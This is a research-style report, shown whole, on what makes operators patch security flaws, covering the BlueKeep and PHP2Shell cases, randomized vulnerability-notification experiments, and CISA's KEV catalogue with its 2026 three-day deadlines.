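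Much of the fall that Bitsight measured may not have been due to patching. Dark Reading reported that only about 850 of the 5,225 machines protected each day had received the patch. TechTarget's figure of 92,000 patched machines by early July works out to almost 2,900 a day, which conflicts with Dark Reading's figure. By either account, a large share of the machines had disappeared from the scan. Their operators may have turned off remote access from the internet, which is a useful mitigation, or the machines may have changed address.

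On November 2, 2019, researchers reported that criminals had begun exploiting BlueKeep, although without a worm, and many news outlets covered it. *Did the recent malicious BlueKeep campaign have any positive impact* (Kopriva, 2019) found that the share of remote-desktop machines that were vulnerable kept falling at about the same pace as in the months before. This is weak evidence against an effect, because the paper came out only eight days after the news and used data from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines. Shodan revisits addresses in batches, so many fixes made that week would not have been visible yet.

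Many machines remained unpatched for years. Security Affairs reported a later count by Kopriva of 246,869 machines still vulnerable to BlueKeep, about a quarter of the original number. The same list included 204,878 machines vulnerable to Heartbleed, at least six years after its patch. Some of the decline in BlueKeep's count must have come from operators retiring old computers, which they do regardless of warnings.

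### PHP2Shell

The most recent famous case involves PHP, a programming language that runs on a large share of the world's web servers. It began with a warning that PHP's maintainers had not acted on. In October 2026 they patched two flaws, together nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run code on a server without logging in.

According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer noticed the first signs of one flaw in 2024. The security team suspected an attacker could use it, but nobody had found a way. Every possible fix had drawbacks, such as breaking other people's extensions to PHP. The team made decisions by consensus and couldn't agree on a fix, so work stalled and restarted for months. The foundation, which pays some of PHP's developers, called the delay "a structural failure".

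On August 11, 2026, the security firm Calif reported a working attack based on the same problem, which it had found in an AI-assisted audit. OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day. Fixing it became the foundation's top security priority, and patches came out 71 days later. The maintainers started this work without any publicity or known attack. The main change was proof that the flaw could be exploited, although the foundation had also hired a developer in July to help with security reports and reorganized its security work that spring.

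The disclosure went according to plan until October 20, when the flaws' CVE numbers began circulating online two days before the intended release. The team published the patches the next day. Amazon had already detected an attempted attack on October 17 (Kelley, 2026, *Speeding Up Patching*), and mass attacks followed soon after the patches appeared (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*). Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts in the 10 hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours after it, and millions by the next day (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*).

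The official advice was to take websites down until a patch was available, according to Deniz (2026) in *php2shell*. Many operators took services offline, including banks and airlines in Japan, as Constantin reports, and government agencies across Europe, according to Censys' *PHP2Shell*. These closures mitigated the risk but did not patch the software.

At the time, German, Dutch and Japanese officials had seen no successful attack. The flaws turned out to be hard to exploit reliably. According to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, a researcher had recorded 35 successful break-ins by October 26 on decoy servers whose setup favored the attacker, but there were no known public reports of a real organization being breached. The security company Palo Alto Networks withdrew an earlier statement linking the flaws to an attack on a European government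 agency.

Deniz describes updating more than 300 websites in 24 hours. He credits update procedures he had automated in advance and an up-to-date list of each server's PHP version. His post also promotes the tool he used, and operators who succeed are more likely to write about it than those who don't. Still, his account shows that publicity can lead to very fast patching when the operator has already prepared. Kelley says that a company that can deliver a patch in minutes will still wait if its staff need days to check that nothing breaks.

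Patching was harder for operators with old software. Arghire reports that many servers ran outdated versions of PHP. Versions 8.1 and older received no official patched release. For three of them, PHP published only source code changes, which operators would have to build into their own copies. A hospital whose booking system depends on PHP 7.4, for example, might have to rewrite parts of it before upgrading.

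This also makes the response hard to measure. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* sorts servers by the version of PHP they report. A server running a patched copy of an old version could still look vulnerable, while sites that had gone offline would drop out of the count.

The October patch for PHP2Shell was also incomplete. On November 19, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reported seven more critical fixes, one of which closed a gap left by the October patch. Operators who had rushed to update in October had to update again within a month.

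### Do defenders act only after harm?

Some operators act before any damage is reported. Durumeric and colleagues detected the first attempt to exploit Heartbleed 21 and a half hours after the announcement, and about half an hour later all but five of the top 100 websites were safe. The researchers watched only a few networks and may have missed earlier attacks elsewhere, but most of those sites can't have been responding to reported damage. In the PHP2Shell closures, banks and governments also accepted an immediate loss of service to avoid a break-in that nobody had yet confirmed.

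In both cases an attack looked imminent, and operators knew exactly what software was at risk. BlueKeep was also a named flaw with a patch, but the expected worm never came, so each week without an attack may have made delay seem safer. The scans started too late to measure the size of that effect.

A real attack doesn't guarantee a repair either. Dahlberg noted that some systems were still vulnerable to the attack WannaCry used a year and a half after the worm spread. Close to 500,000 machines were still infected with Conficker, another worm, almost 11 years after its release. Their owners may not have noticed the infection, or may have forgotten the machines existed, and more news coverage probably wouldn't help with either.

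The difficulty of the repair also matters. Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021, was in a small logging component contained in many other products. An operator could learn about the flaw from the news and still not know which of the products it used were affected. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigated the flaw, expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer.

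Automatic updates can patch a machine even if its operator ignores the warning, but they probably explain little of the fall in BlueKeep exposure that Bitsight measured. Dahlberg found that between May 31 and July 23 the number of vulnerable servers fell while the number of vulnerable workstations hardly changed. If automatic updates had caused the fall, the number of vulnerable workstations would probably have dropped at least as much, since workstations are usually easier to restart. Most machines that updated themselves had presumably done so before the scans began.

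The two rounds of PHP patches offer a better way to isolate the effect of publicity, because they were for the same software and many of the same operators had to install both by the same procedure. If the November release received much less attention, researchers could check how many of the servers updated within a week in October were updated as quickly in November. They would have to exclude servers that update automatically and account for operators who had tired of emergency work or improved their procedures since October. A large drop among the remaining servers would suggest that publicity was a major reason operators patched quickly in October.

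## Which direct notices get operators to fix a flaw?

Telling operators about a flaw in their own systems usually gets more of them to fix it, but the size of the effect varies widely. Two large international email campaigns raised the share of operators who fixed the flaw by zero to about 11 percentage points. Two German experiments raised it by more than 40 points, partly because the researchers looked up every address by hand and chose problems that were easy to fix. Letters have worked better than emails. Changing the sender or the wording has had inconsistent effects.

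### Writing to the operator or to an intermediary

WHOIS, the public register of domain names and internet addresses, often lists an email address for reporting abuse. *You've Got Vulnerability* (Li, Durumeric and colleagues, 2016) compared writing to that address with going through a CERT, a team that coordinates the response to attacks, usually for a whole country. The study covered three kinds of flaw that scans had found. About 46,000 industrial control systems, which run factory and building equipment, were open to anyone online. About 181,000 machines had looser firewall rules for IPv6, the newer internet addressing system, than for the older one. Attackers could use another 84,000 servers to flood a victim with traffic.

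The researchers divided the operators' contacts at random. They emailed some directly, with either a short or a detailed message. For others, they wrote to the national CERT or asked US-CERT, the American team, to pass the information on. Every trial except the firewall trial had a control group that received nothing. In the firewall trial, the researchers had to notify everyone before another team published its findings, so they used the 25 days before the notices as the comparison.

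Two days after the notices were sent, 9.8% of the firewall contacts who had received a detailed email had fixed at least one machine. The share was 3.1% where a national CERT had received the notice and 1.4% where US-CERT had. For industrial systems, the figures were 6.8%, 1.7% and 1.0%. After two weeks, the repair rate among contacts who had received the detailed email was 2.4 times the control group's for firewalls and three times for industrial systems. No more than 18% of contacts in the best group had fixed anything, and many of those had fixed only some of their machines.

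The notices had no measurable effect on the servers that attackers could use to flood other systems with traffic. Several earlier campaigns had tried to warn the operators of these servers, and attackers were already using the servers, so the ones still open probably belonged to people who don't respond to warnings.

The US-CERT group did no better than the control group. Li and colleagues suspect that US-CERT never forwarded the list, and one national team told them it had received nothing. An intermediary can therefore stop a notice from reaching operators, but results vary by intermediary. A later campaign through national incident-response teams ended with fixes for 97.96% of the affected domains and 53.59% of the affected nameservers, which tell computers where to find a domain. The nameservers that stayed unfixed must have served few domains, so a small number of large operators may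 account for most of the fixed domains. The campaign ran for years, so operators would have fixed some of these systems anyway, and it had no simple control group to show how many.

Notifying operators through their customers doesn't seem to help either. In *Make notifications great again*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2017) reported another nameserver flaw either to the companies running the servers or to the owners of the domains on them. Writing to the companies directly worked slightly better, even though, in principle, the owners had more reason to care and a complaint from a paying customer should have prompted the company to act.

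### Getting someone to read it

Most emailed notices never reach anyone who can act on them. In *Hey, You Have a Problem* (2016), researchers sent 35,832 reports about vulnerable websites, but only 2,064 (5.8%) reached recipients. When a site's owner read a report, the chance of a repair was about 40%. Together, these rates imply about 2.3 repairs for every 100 reports sent. After a month, 74.5% of the sites were still exploitable.

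In *Didn’t You Hear Me?* (2018), Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues looked for the points at which notices were lost. They scanned the million most popular websites and found more than 24,000 with one of two flaws. Some ran an outdated version of WordPress, a program for building websites. Others had left a folder from Git, a tool for tracking changes to code, where anyone could download it and perhaps find passwords. The researchers randomly assigned 3,934 sites to a control group and divided the rest into six groups that received different emails. They sent two reminders and measured repairs for six weeks.

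About 24% of the notified Git sites were fixed, compared with 13% in the control group. For WordPress the figures were 17% and 14%, and only one of the six emails had a statistically significant effect. WordPress had offered automatic updates since 2013, so sites still outdated in 2017 were probably neglected.

Every email sent to 13% of the Git sites and 15% of the WordPress sites bounced. Spam filters seem to have caught many more emails. One version of the email contained an image that let the researchers record when someone opened the message. They recorded an opening for 10% of the Git sites whose mail Google handled, and for 37% of those that used neither Google nor Microsoft. Adding a digital signature to prove who had sent the email did not reliably help. Only about a quarter of the Git operators who opened the email went on to read the full report.

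The researchers then tried other channels on operators who had not reacted. They reached 364 sites by letter, phone, web form, social media or an email address found by hand. Operators opened the report for 8 of the 46 sites phoned and 10 of the 67 sent letters, but for none of the 91 emailed. The work took about 60 hours, and operators fixed the flaw on 19 sites after reading the report, or roughly three hours per repair. This was a hard test for any channel, because every operator in the sample had already failed to respond to several emails.

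Maass, Clement and Hollick (2021), in *Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day*, gave letters a fairer test. They studied 1,359 operators of German websites that exposed private files, such as database backups or pages listing the server's settings. German law requires most websites to publish contact details, which the researchers collected by hand. They randomly assigned operators to receive a letter, an email or nothing. After a month, 59.0% of operators sent letters had fixed every reported problem on all their sites, compared with 40.0% of those sent emails and 4.3% of those sent nothing. This measure is stricter than that of Li and colleagues, who counted a contact as a success if it had fixed even one machine.

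Letters may work better than emails mainly because people are more likely to read them. Some recipients replied or opened a linked web page, so they had certainly seen the message. Among them, 90.3% of those sent letters and 85.3% of those sent emails fixed everything. That gap is 5 percentage points, compared with 19 among all recipients, although these recipients are also more motivated than average. Sending 500 letters cost about €400 and took five hours of work.

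Reminders have had mixed results. Li and colleagues sent a second message a month after the first, but it had no effect. For the Git sites, Stock and colleagues saw further repairs after the first reminder but none after the second.

### The sender and the reason given

The largest effect of wording comes from an experiment about a legal problem that attackers could not use to break in. Maass, Stöver and colleagues (2020), in *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web*, contacted German websites that used Google Analytics, a service that records visits, without shortening visitors' internet addresses. A German court had ruled that this broke data protection law. They chose this error because they could detect it with certainty and owners had no technical reason to leave it unfixed.

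Researchers collected contact details for 4,594 owners and tested 18 kinds of message. Each was a letter or an email from a university law group, a university computer science group or a private citizen. It described the problem as a privacy issue, a breach of EU data protection law, or a breach that could lead to a fine. After two months and one reminder, 56.6% of notified owners had fixed the problem, compared with 9.2% of the control group.

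About five weeks after the first message, and before the reminder, owners had fixed roughly 30% of cases where the message mentioned only privacy, 43% where it cited the law and 50% where it also mentioned the possible fine. The sender made less difference. By the end of the study, 59.7% of owners contacted by the law group had made the repair, compared with 54.0% of those contacted by the computer scientists. The citizen's rate, 56.1%, was not statistically different from either. Letters again did better than emails, at 60.3% compared with 49.1%. Across all combinations, repair rates ranged from 33.9% for emails from the computer scientists about privacy to 76.3% for letters from the law group about legal compliance.

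Trust does not explain these results well. In a survey of 477 owners, respondents rated the citizen's message the least trustworthy, yet owners acted on it about as often as on the others. The researchers suggest that recipients considered whether the sender might take legal action, and some may have seen a stranger's letter as the first step toward it. Of the people who explained why they trusted the message, 13% mentioned the logo or letterhead, while 18% of those who explained their distrust mentioned the layout.

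Hennig, Veit and colleagues, in *I believe it’s incredibly difficult to fight against this flood of spam* (2025), found no such differences. They studied websites that criminals had altered so that some search results led visitors to fake shops. For the study, a university, the site's own hosting company or Germany's federal CERT emailed 581 German sites, while another 205 sites received nothing. Each sender used a neutral version, one that warned of technical consequences such as the host blocking the site, and one that warned of damage to the site's reputation.

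Eight weeks later, after one reminder, 42% of the notified sites were clean. The average time to repair, capped at eight weeks, was 40 to 42 days for sites notified by the three senders and 52 days for the control group. Neither the sender nor the wording made a statistically significant difference. Technical warnings from hosts did no better than their neutral messages, even though one host warned customers that it would suspend their sites after a set date and had the power to do so.

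The results may conflict partly because Hennig and colleagues' main comparison of senders and wordings covered only 334 sites, about 37 for each combination, so it could have missed a moderate effect. Hosting companies also wrote only to their own customers, so senders were not assigned fully at random. The most important difference is probably which consequence the notices mentioned. Hennig and colleagues had wanted to test a legal warning but found too little basis in German law for holding the owners of hacked sites liable. They cite a study by Utz and colleagues in which mentioning fines also raised repair rates. A plausible threat of a fine therefore seems to work, but the evidence for other ways of stressing consequences is weak.

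Describing a possible attack can make a notice less effective. Maass, Clement and Hollick added an explanation of how an attacker could use the exposed files to half of their message types. The repair rate for letters fell from 64.3% to 51.9%, while the rate for emails hardly changed (39.3% to 40.4%). The fall came from operators who had exposed a page of server settings. The researchers could not explain the fall, but suggest that the added detail may have looked like a scammer's pressure or made the risk seem smaller than a plain statement that the page shouldn't be public. For the more serious leaks, repair rates rose when the message described an attack, but those groups were too small to support a firm conclusion.

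### Letting recipients check the flaw themselves

Recipients often ask for a way to confirm that a warning is true, and many use one if they get it. Maass, Stöver and colleagues linked to a web page that tested any site for the Google Analytics problem, and 47% of notified owners apparently used it. Owners who used it and fixed the problem typically did so about two hours after their first test. In the study of exposed files, 90% of those who opened the checking page before making a repair went on to fix everything.

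These figures do not show that the tools caused repairs. Someone who clicks on the link has already read the message and taken it seriously. Every message in both experiments included the link, so there was no comparison group without it. *Make notifications great again*, the one direct comparison, gave some recipients a website that demonstrated the flaw on their own server. It found no evidence that the website worked better than an ordinary message, and few people used it.

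A checking tool may still be worth providing because it helps operators find out whether a repair worked and saves the sender from answering the same questions repeatedly.

### Cutting off the connection

An internet provider can make a notice almost impossible to miss by restricting the customer's connection. In *Tell Me You Fixed It*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) studied a European provider that did this to home customers whose devices attackers could use to flood others with traffic. When customers with restricted connections tried to browse the web, they saw a page that explained the problem and how to fix it.

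The provider's procedure came close to an experiment, though it was not planned as one. Once a week, the provider took a list of affected customers in random order and quarantined as many as it had room for. It then emailed others until staff ran out of time, and did nothing about the rest. Among customers who received only one kind of notice, 87% of those quarantined and 75% of those emailed fixed the problem. Among those who received no notice, 53% appeared to have fixed it.

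The 53% overstates how many customers fixed the problem without a notice. Almost 30% of the customers who received no notice appeared in the scans only once, and many of their devices had probably been switched off or moved to another network. Excluding all of them lowers the figure to about a third. Fewer than 1% of notified customers appeared only once, so the comparison between quarantine and email is more reliable.

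Quarantined customers could restore their connection without fixing the problem, by filling in a form and pressing a button, at least the first two times in a month. Two-thirds did so, and 86% of them had fixed the problem. Most of quarantine's 12-point advantage may therefore have come from interrupting people rather than from keeping them offline until they made a repair. About 11% of notified customers complained about the disruption. An internet provider could hardly cut off a hospital in the same way, because that might endanger patients.

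### Why notices that arrive still fail

Many people overlook the message. Hennig and colleagues phoned the owners of sites that were still compromised after eight weeks. Of the 168 who answered but declined a full interview, 75 said they did not know about the email. Of the 42 who agreed to one, 28 had read the email but still not fixed their site. Some owners did not think the problem mattered for them.

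Reading the notice helps much less when the repair is difficult or the site is neglected. Of the operators who opened the full report from Stock and colleagues, roughly three-quarters of those with a Git flaw fixed it, but only about a third of those with outdated WordPress did. When the researchers asked the second group why, only 15 people replied. Six thought a repair was unnecessary, and others feared an update would break their site's extensions or said someone else was responsible for it.

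For *Behind the Curtain* (2025), Stivala, Mrowczynski and colleagues interviewed people at 24 hosting providers and web agencies in 11 countries. All but three knew about vulnerability notifications, and many handled them routinely. Most cared more about whether a report contained evidence, such as server logs or a demonstration of the flaw, than about who had sent it.

Almost all hosting providers would remove a fake login page or malicious software from a customer's site, but if the site merely had a flaw that someone could exploit, most forwarded the notice to the customer or did nothing. They saw their job as keeping the servers running and considered the website's code the customer's responsibility.

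Cheap hosting contracts leave little money for repairs, and staff at some companies face an overwhelming number of reports each day. An employee who updates an unfamiliar website may also break it and make the company liable. One web agency said it withheld updates to its own software partly to encourage customers to buy a new version.

Suppose a web agency built a hospital's appointment website and a hosting company runs the server. A researcher finds a flaw in the website and writes to the abuse address in WHOIS, which belongs to the host. The host forwards the message to the hospital's billing contact, who assumes the agency will fix it. But the agency's contract ended when the site went live, so the flaw remains even though everyone has followed their contract.

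The interviews can't show how common this is. The participants were volunteers describing their own conduct, and hosting companies have an interest in placing responsibility on customers. Still, the participants' account fits the experimental results, in which many notices reached somebody but led to only a partial repair or none.

### The results compared

| Feature of the notice | Main results | Do the studies agree? |
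|---|---|---|
| Sender | Law group 59.7%, computer scientists 54.0% (Maass, Stöver and colleagues); no difference between university, host and CERT (Hennig and colleagues) | No |
| Channel: letter or email | 59.0% and 40.0% (Maass, Clement and Hollick); 60.3% and 49.1% (Maass, Stöver and colleagues) | Yes, but both studies were German |
| Channel: direct or through a national CERT | 9.8% and 3.1% after two days for firewalls (Li and colleagues) | Unclear; the later campaign did well but lacked a simple control |
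| Content: consequences | About 50% with a fine, 30% with privacy only (Maass, Stöver and colleagues); no effect of technical or reputational warnings (Hennig and colleagues) | For fines, yes; for other consequences, little support |
| Content: description of an attack | Letters 51.9% with it, 64.3% without (Maass, Clement and Hollick) | One study |
| Content: more detail | Faster repairs at first, but no statistically significant difference (Li and colleagues) | Mostly; earlier work also favors detail |
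| Proof: a way to test one's own system | No benefit found (*Make notifications great again*) | One direct comparison |
| Compulsion: quarantine | 87%, compared with 75% for email (Çetin and colleagues) | One natural experiment on this kind of flaw |

The most consistent result is that operators are more likely to fix a flaw if they are notified, although notices failed for the flooding servers and barely helped with WordPress. The size of the effect varies so much between studies that averaging the results makes little sense. The studies covered different flaws, counted repairs differently and used contact details of very different quality.

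### What carries over to a capability report

None of the experiments tested a general warning, so their repair rates can't predict the effect of a capability report, but they do suggest a rough upper limit. In the international campaigns, emails listing an operator's own vulnerable machines raised the repair rate by about 11 percentage points at best. A report that leaves operators to find their own flaws will probably add less, unless it gets enough news coverage to reach people the emails missed.

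The gap between knowing about a risk and acting on it also exists for capability reports. Most WordPress operators who opened a report about a flaw in their own site still left it unfixed, and a reader of a capability report has less reason to act. Such readers are probably also unsure who is responsible for acting. A hospital director who reads that AI models can break into company networks may assume that the hosting company or an IT contractor will deal with it.

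The experiment with letters also gives some reason to doubt that describing attacks in a capability report is enough to get operators to fix flaws. However, the experiment concerned minor leaks, so its result may not hold for serious flaws.

Letters, legal warnings and quarantine keep their advantages only if someone turns the report of a flaw into notices to individual operators. For example, once a maintainer has patched a flaw that a model found, a national agency could scan for machines that still have it and send each operator a list of its affected machines. The German experiments support sending a letter to the person legally responsible, and the interviews suggest also writing to whoever maintains the affected software. The 59% repair rate for letters would still be too optimistic for most hospitals, since deleting an exposed file is much easier than taking a remote-access server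 offline to patch it.

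## Do binding deadlines work better than advice?

US federal agencies are legally required to fix certain flaws by dates that CISA sets, and they meet those dates more often than organizations that can ignore them. In Bitsight data from 2024, the difference averaged about 15 percentage points, although the agencies still missed many deadlines. In June 2026 CISA cut the time allowed for the most dangerous flaws to three days, partly because of AI. Agencies don't have to meet the new deadlines until December 7, 2026, so it is too early to tell how well they will do.

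### The 2021 directive

Federal civilian agencies must follow binding operational directives, which don't apply to national security systems, state and local governments, or private companies. CISA's *BOD 22-01*, from November 2021, created the KEV catalogue and required agencies to fix each flaw on it by a stated date.

CISA lists a flaw if it has a CVE number, attackers have tried to use it, and a fix exists. *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024) found that CISA at first mostly gave agencies two weeks or six months to fix a flaw, and from the spring of 2022 mostly gave them three weeks. A few urgent flaws had a deadline of one week. Agencies also had to report their progress, but according to SecurityWeek they faced no penalty for missing a deadline.

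Anyone can read the catalogue, and many companies use it to decide what to patch. Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue at CISA, warns in *KEVology* against treating it as a simple checklist. He describes it as a signal to help operators set priorities.

### Federal agencies compared with other organizations

Because the list and its dates are public, researchers can compare how organizations with and without a legal duty deal with the same flaws. Edwards did this using Bitsight's internet scans, which could detect about a fifth of the listed flaws. Federal agencies fixed 63% more of the flaws on time than other organizations did, an average difference of about 15 percentage points. For critical flaws with a one-week deadline, agencies were on time in 53.6% of cases and other organizations in 34.2%.

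Publicity can't easily explain this gap, since both groups could read the same news about the same flaws. Size may explain part of it, because federal agencies are large and Edwards found that organizations with more employees fix listed flaws faster. Being a government body doesn't seem to help by itself, since the government sector as a whole, which includes state and local bodies, was among the slowest to fix them.

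CISA's own figures also suggest that binding deadlines work better than advice. When the catalogue reached 1,000 entries, CISA reported that the share of listed flaws exposed for 45 days or more had fallen by 72% in federal agencies and by 31% among state and local governments and infrastructure operators that had signed up for its scanning service. If the share had started at 50% in both groups, it would have fallen to 14% in the agencies and about 35% in the other group.

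CISA scans federal agencies too, so both groups were learning about flaws in their own systems. Comparing them therefore gives better evidence of an order's effect than comparing agencies with organizations that had received no notice. But CISA was judging its own program, and the organizations in the scanning service had volunteered. The earliest entries in the catalogue also tended to be old flaws, so the share open for a long time would probably have fallen in both groups as CISA added newer ones.

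According to another CISA figure, reported by The Record, the agencies' exposure to attack through listed flaws on internet-facing systems fell 79% between fiscal years 2022 and 2023, even though the catalogue grew. This figure is closer to a measure of risk than CISA's count of 12 million repairs, which could rise simply because agencies had more flaws to fix. However, the figure has no comparison group.

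Legally requiring an agency to fix a security flaw doesn't guarantee that it will. According to The Register, one federal agency missed a deadline by more than three months, and attackers broke in through the unpatched flaw in Adobe's ColdFusion software.

### Are listed flaws fixed faster because they are listed?

Edwards also compared listed flaws with unlisted ones across more than a million organizations, nearly all of them not bound by CISA's deadlines. Half of the listed flaws were gone after 174 days, compared with 621 days for the unlisted ones. The Register took this as a sign that the catalogue was influencing private companies.

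Organizations might have fixed the flaws on CISA's list quickly anyway, because those flaws tend to be more severe. Nearly 60% of the listed flaws in the study had the highest severity rating, compared with 30% of the unlisted ones. When Edwards compared flaws of similar severity, the gap in repair speed shrank. Organizations fixed critical flaws 2.6 times as fast if they were on the list and high-severity flaws 1.8 times as fast, but there was almost no difference for medium-severity flaws.

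Accounting for severity ratings removes only part of the problem. Journalists and security companies are likely to give more attention to a flaw that attackers are using than to an equally severe one that they aren't. Every listed flaw also has a fix, while some unlisted ones may not. Within the catalogue, organizations fixed flaws known to be used in ransomware attacks about 2.5 times as fast as the rest, so the danger itself seems to matter a good deal.

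The gap between listed and unlisted flaws was also much smaller in the more recent Moody's study, which found 87 days for listed flaws and 107 for unlisted ones. The two studies' samples differ too much to show that the catalogue has lost influence, but it almost certainly doesn't account for the whole 447-day difference in Edwards's data.

A better test would follow flaws that CISA listed long after their patches came out. If organizations began fixing these flaws faster right after the listing, without a new attack in the news, the listing would be the likely cause. If federal agencies sped up more than other organizations, that would suggest that their legal duty had an effect beyond that of the listing itself.

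### The new deadlines

CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), issued on June 10, replaced the 2021 directive and an older one on internet-facing systems. CISA wrote that attackers' use of AI may further shorten the time between a patch's release and the exploitation of the flaw it fixes. The Record's *CISA to require federal agencies to patch some cyber vulnerabilities* quoted Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, as saying that defenders can't take weeks to patch systems that attackers can exploit automatically and in large numbers.

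The agencies must now answer four questions about each flaw. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* defines them as follows:

- **Listed:** Is the flaw in the KEV catalogue?
- **Exposed:** Can untrusted people reach the affected machine over a public network?
- **Automatable:** Can attackers reliably automate every step from finding a target to exploiting it?
- **Control:** Would an attacker gain total control of the software, or all the information on the system, rather than something more limited?

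The answers determine the deadline:

| Flaw and machine | Not automatable, partial control | Not automatable, total control | Automatable, partial control | Automatable, total control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlisted, not exposed | Next upgrade | Next upgrade | 60 days | 60 days |
| Unlisted, exposed | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| Listed, not exposed | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and check |
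| Listed, exposed | 14 days | 3 days and check | 3 days | 3 days and check |

"Next upgrade" means the next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild of the machine. "Check" means the agency must also investigate whether someone has already broken in. Under the table's shortest deadline, an agency must fix a flaw within three days if at least three of the four answers are yes.

Suppose the hospital from the earlier examples belonged to the federal government. Its remote-access server has a flaw listed in the KEV catalogue that gives attackers total control, though they can't yet automate the attack. Since the server is on the internet, the engineers have three days to fix it and must check for a break-in. If they take the server off the internet, the deadline becomes 14 days. Staff lose remote access, but the hospital is safer in the meantime.

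Another flaw is in a scheduling program that only machines inside the hospital can reach. It would also give an attacker total control, but CISA hasn't listed it and the attack can't yet be automated, so the engineers can leave it until the next major upgrade, which may be years away. If attackers started using the flaw and CISA listed it, the deadline would become 14 days. If someone then built an AI tool that reliably automated the whole attack, the deadline would fall to three days, and the engineers would have to check for a break-in.

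Progress in AI can therefore shorten a deadline even if nothing changes in the hospital's own network. FedRAMP (2026), the US program that certifies cloud services for government use, has gone further by telling cloud providers to assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless there is evidence that they can't. If that assumption were applied to CISA's table, no flaw could wait for the next upgrade.

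### Checking for an earlier break-in

The 2021 directive focused on fixing flaws, but fixing a flaw doesn't remove an attacker who has already used it to get in. The new investigation is meant to catch such intruders.

Inside Privacy, a legal blog, describes CISA's recommended schedule, which starts when the flaw enters the catalogue. Within two hours, the agency should work out which systems are affected and assemble a team. During the first day, staff should copy evidence from the machines' memory before installing the patch, because a shutdown would erase that evidence. They should also begin isolating affected systems. On the second day, they should look for signs such as unauthorized logins, stolen data, or changes that would let an intruder return. By the end of the third day, they should have a report and a decision on what to do next.

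This could reduce harm from attacks that exploited a flaw before its patch existed, which a fast patch can't undo. It also means more work during the same three days. In a hospital with two engineers, one might be copying evidence from a server while the other needs it free to install the patch.

### Can more than a hundred agencies patch in three days?

In CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*, Beardsley said he was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could meet a three-day deadline today, and he expected such deadlines to be frequent. A legal analysis, *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), called the schedule "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic".

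CISA says very few flaws will need such a fast response. At one large agency, it found that only 1% of cases fell into the three-day group, while more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade. Butera told reporters that CISA had discussed the deadlines with several agencies. He said in Nextgov's *CISA directive revamps how agencies prioritize vulnerable systems* that CISA chose three days instead of 24 hours because it wanted a fast deadline that agencies could meet.

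The 1% figure is helpful but inconclusive. It comes from a single agency, and a large agency with a million cases would still have 10,000 in that group. The frequency of emergencies also matters. CISA added about 17 flaws a month to the catalogue in 2023. If a quarter of such additions affected an agency and met the three-day conditions, its engineers would face about one new emergency a week.

Letting engineers put off fixing the other flaws saves less time than the 60% suggests if one routine update would have fixed many of them at once. It saves more time when each flaw needs its own tests and planned shutdown.

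Past performance also gives reason for doubt. In Edwards's data, agencies met the one-week deadline for critical flaws only slightly more than half the time, and they now have three days. Most will probably miss some of the new deadlines at first. They could still patch faster than before, which would reduce their exposure even if their compliance rate looked poor.

Agencies also need to know which deadline applies. CISA says it publishes ratings for automation and control for every CVE number. In *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA’s Accelerated Remediation Timelines*, Garrity counted such ratings for only 45.8% of them, which would leave agencies to assess the rest themselves. His company, VulnCheck, has an interest in pointing out this gap because it sells ratings that fill it. A missing rating would still be a problem for an agency with three days to act.

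### Compliance is not the same as lower exposure

CISA gave agencies 180 days to start meeting the timelines. That period ends on December 7, 2026, according to both FedRAMP and the legal analysis. Agencies had to update their procedures by early August, but a new procedure shows only that an agency has planned a response. Repairs made before December 7 can't show how well agencies comply with the new deadlines, which didn't yet apply. The older figures from Edwards and CISA measure compliance with longer deadlines.

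According to Sistany (2026), in *After Cheap Discovery*, an agency's deadline starts when CISA lists the flaw or when the agency finds it on a machine and updates a central dashboard, whichever comes first. Because finding a flaw can start the deadline, agencies could have a reason to search less. Sistany argues that the dashboard limits this problem because agencies have to report automatically or file manual updates every two weeks, so CISA can see if they search less.

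IANS Research's *Prep for CISA’s New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026) treats the data as less reliable, because the dashboard depends on agencies to keep it up to date and many of them have blocked the internet addresses CISA uses for its external scans. If an agency's scanner misses a machine and CISA can't scan it either, the machine may be vulnerable without appearing in the compliance figures.

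An agency can also follow every rule and remain exposed. The hospital can leave the flaw in its scheduling program unfixed until the next upgrade and still comply with the directive. Securin, a security company, points out that the table rates each flaw separately, while attackers often combine them. In its example, two flaws each look minor enough to wait, but an attacker enters through one in a web server and uses the other, inside the network, to take over the organization's accounts.

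CISA puts internet-facing machines first because, Paubox reports, the agency has found that attackers already inside a network usually move around with the network's ordinary tools instead of exploiting more flaws. If so, closing the entry points should prevent more harm than patching the same number of internal machines. The argument would weaken if AI made it much easier to find and combine internal flaws.

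### Rules and contracts outside the federal government

European law puts pressure on both makers and operators of software, but it rarely sets a deadline for fixing a particular flaw. Since September 11, 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours. The act's patching requirements don't apply until December 11, 2027.

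Sistany argues that this leaves a gap, because a company can find a flaw, decide not to fix it, and have nothing to report until someone exploits it. A compliance specialist he consulted thought companies would fix flaws early to avoid the 24-hour duty. Sistany accepts that the rule may change which flaws engineers fix first, but doubts it will help them fix more in total. It might draw them toward flaws that outsiders could easily find and away from deeper ones.

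NIS2, an EU law on the security of essential services, requires operators to have a process for handling flaws. Sistany notes that this doesn't require them to fix any specific flaw by a given date. A hospital could document its process, follow it, and still leave a dangerous server unpatched for months. There is little reason yet to credit either EU law with faster repairs.

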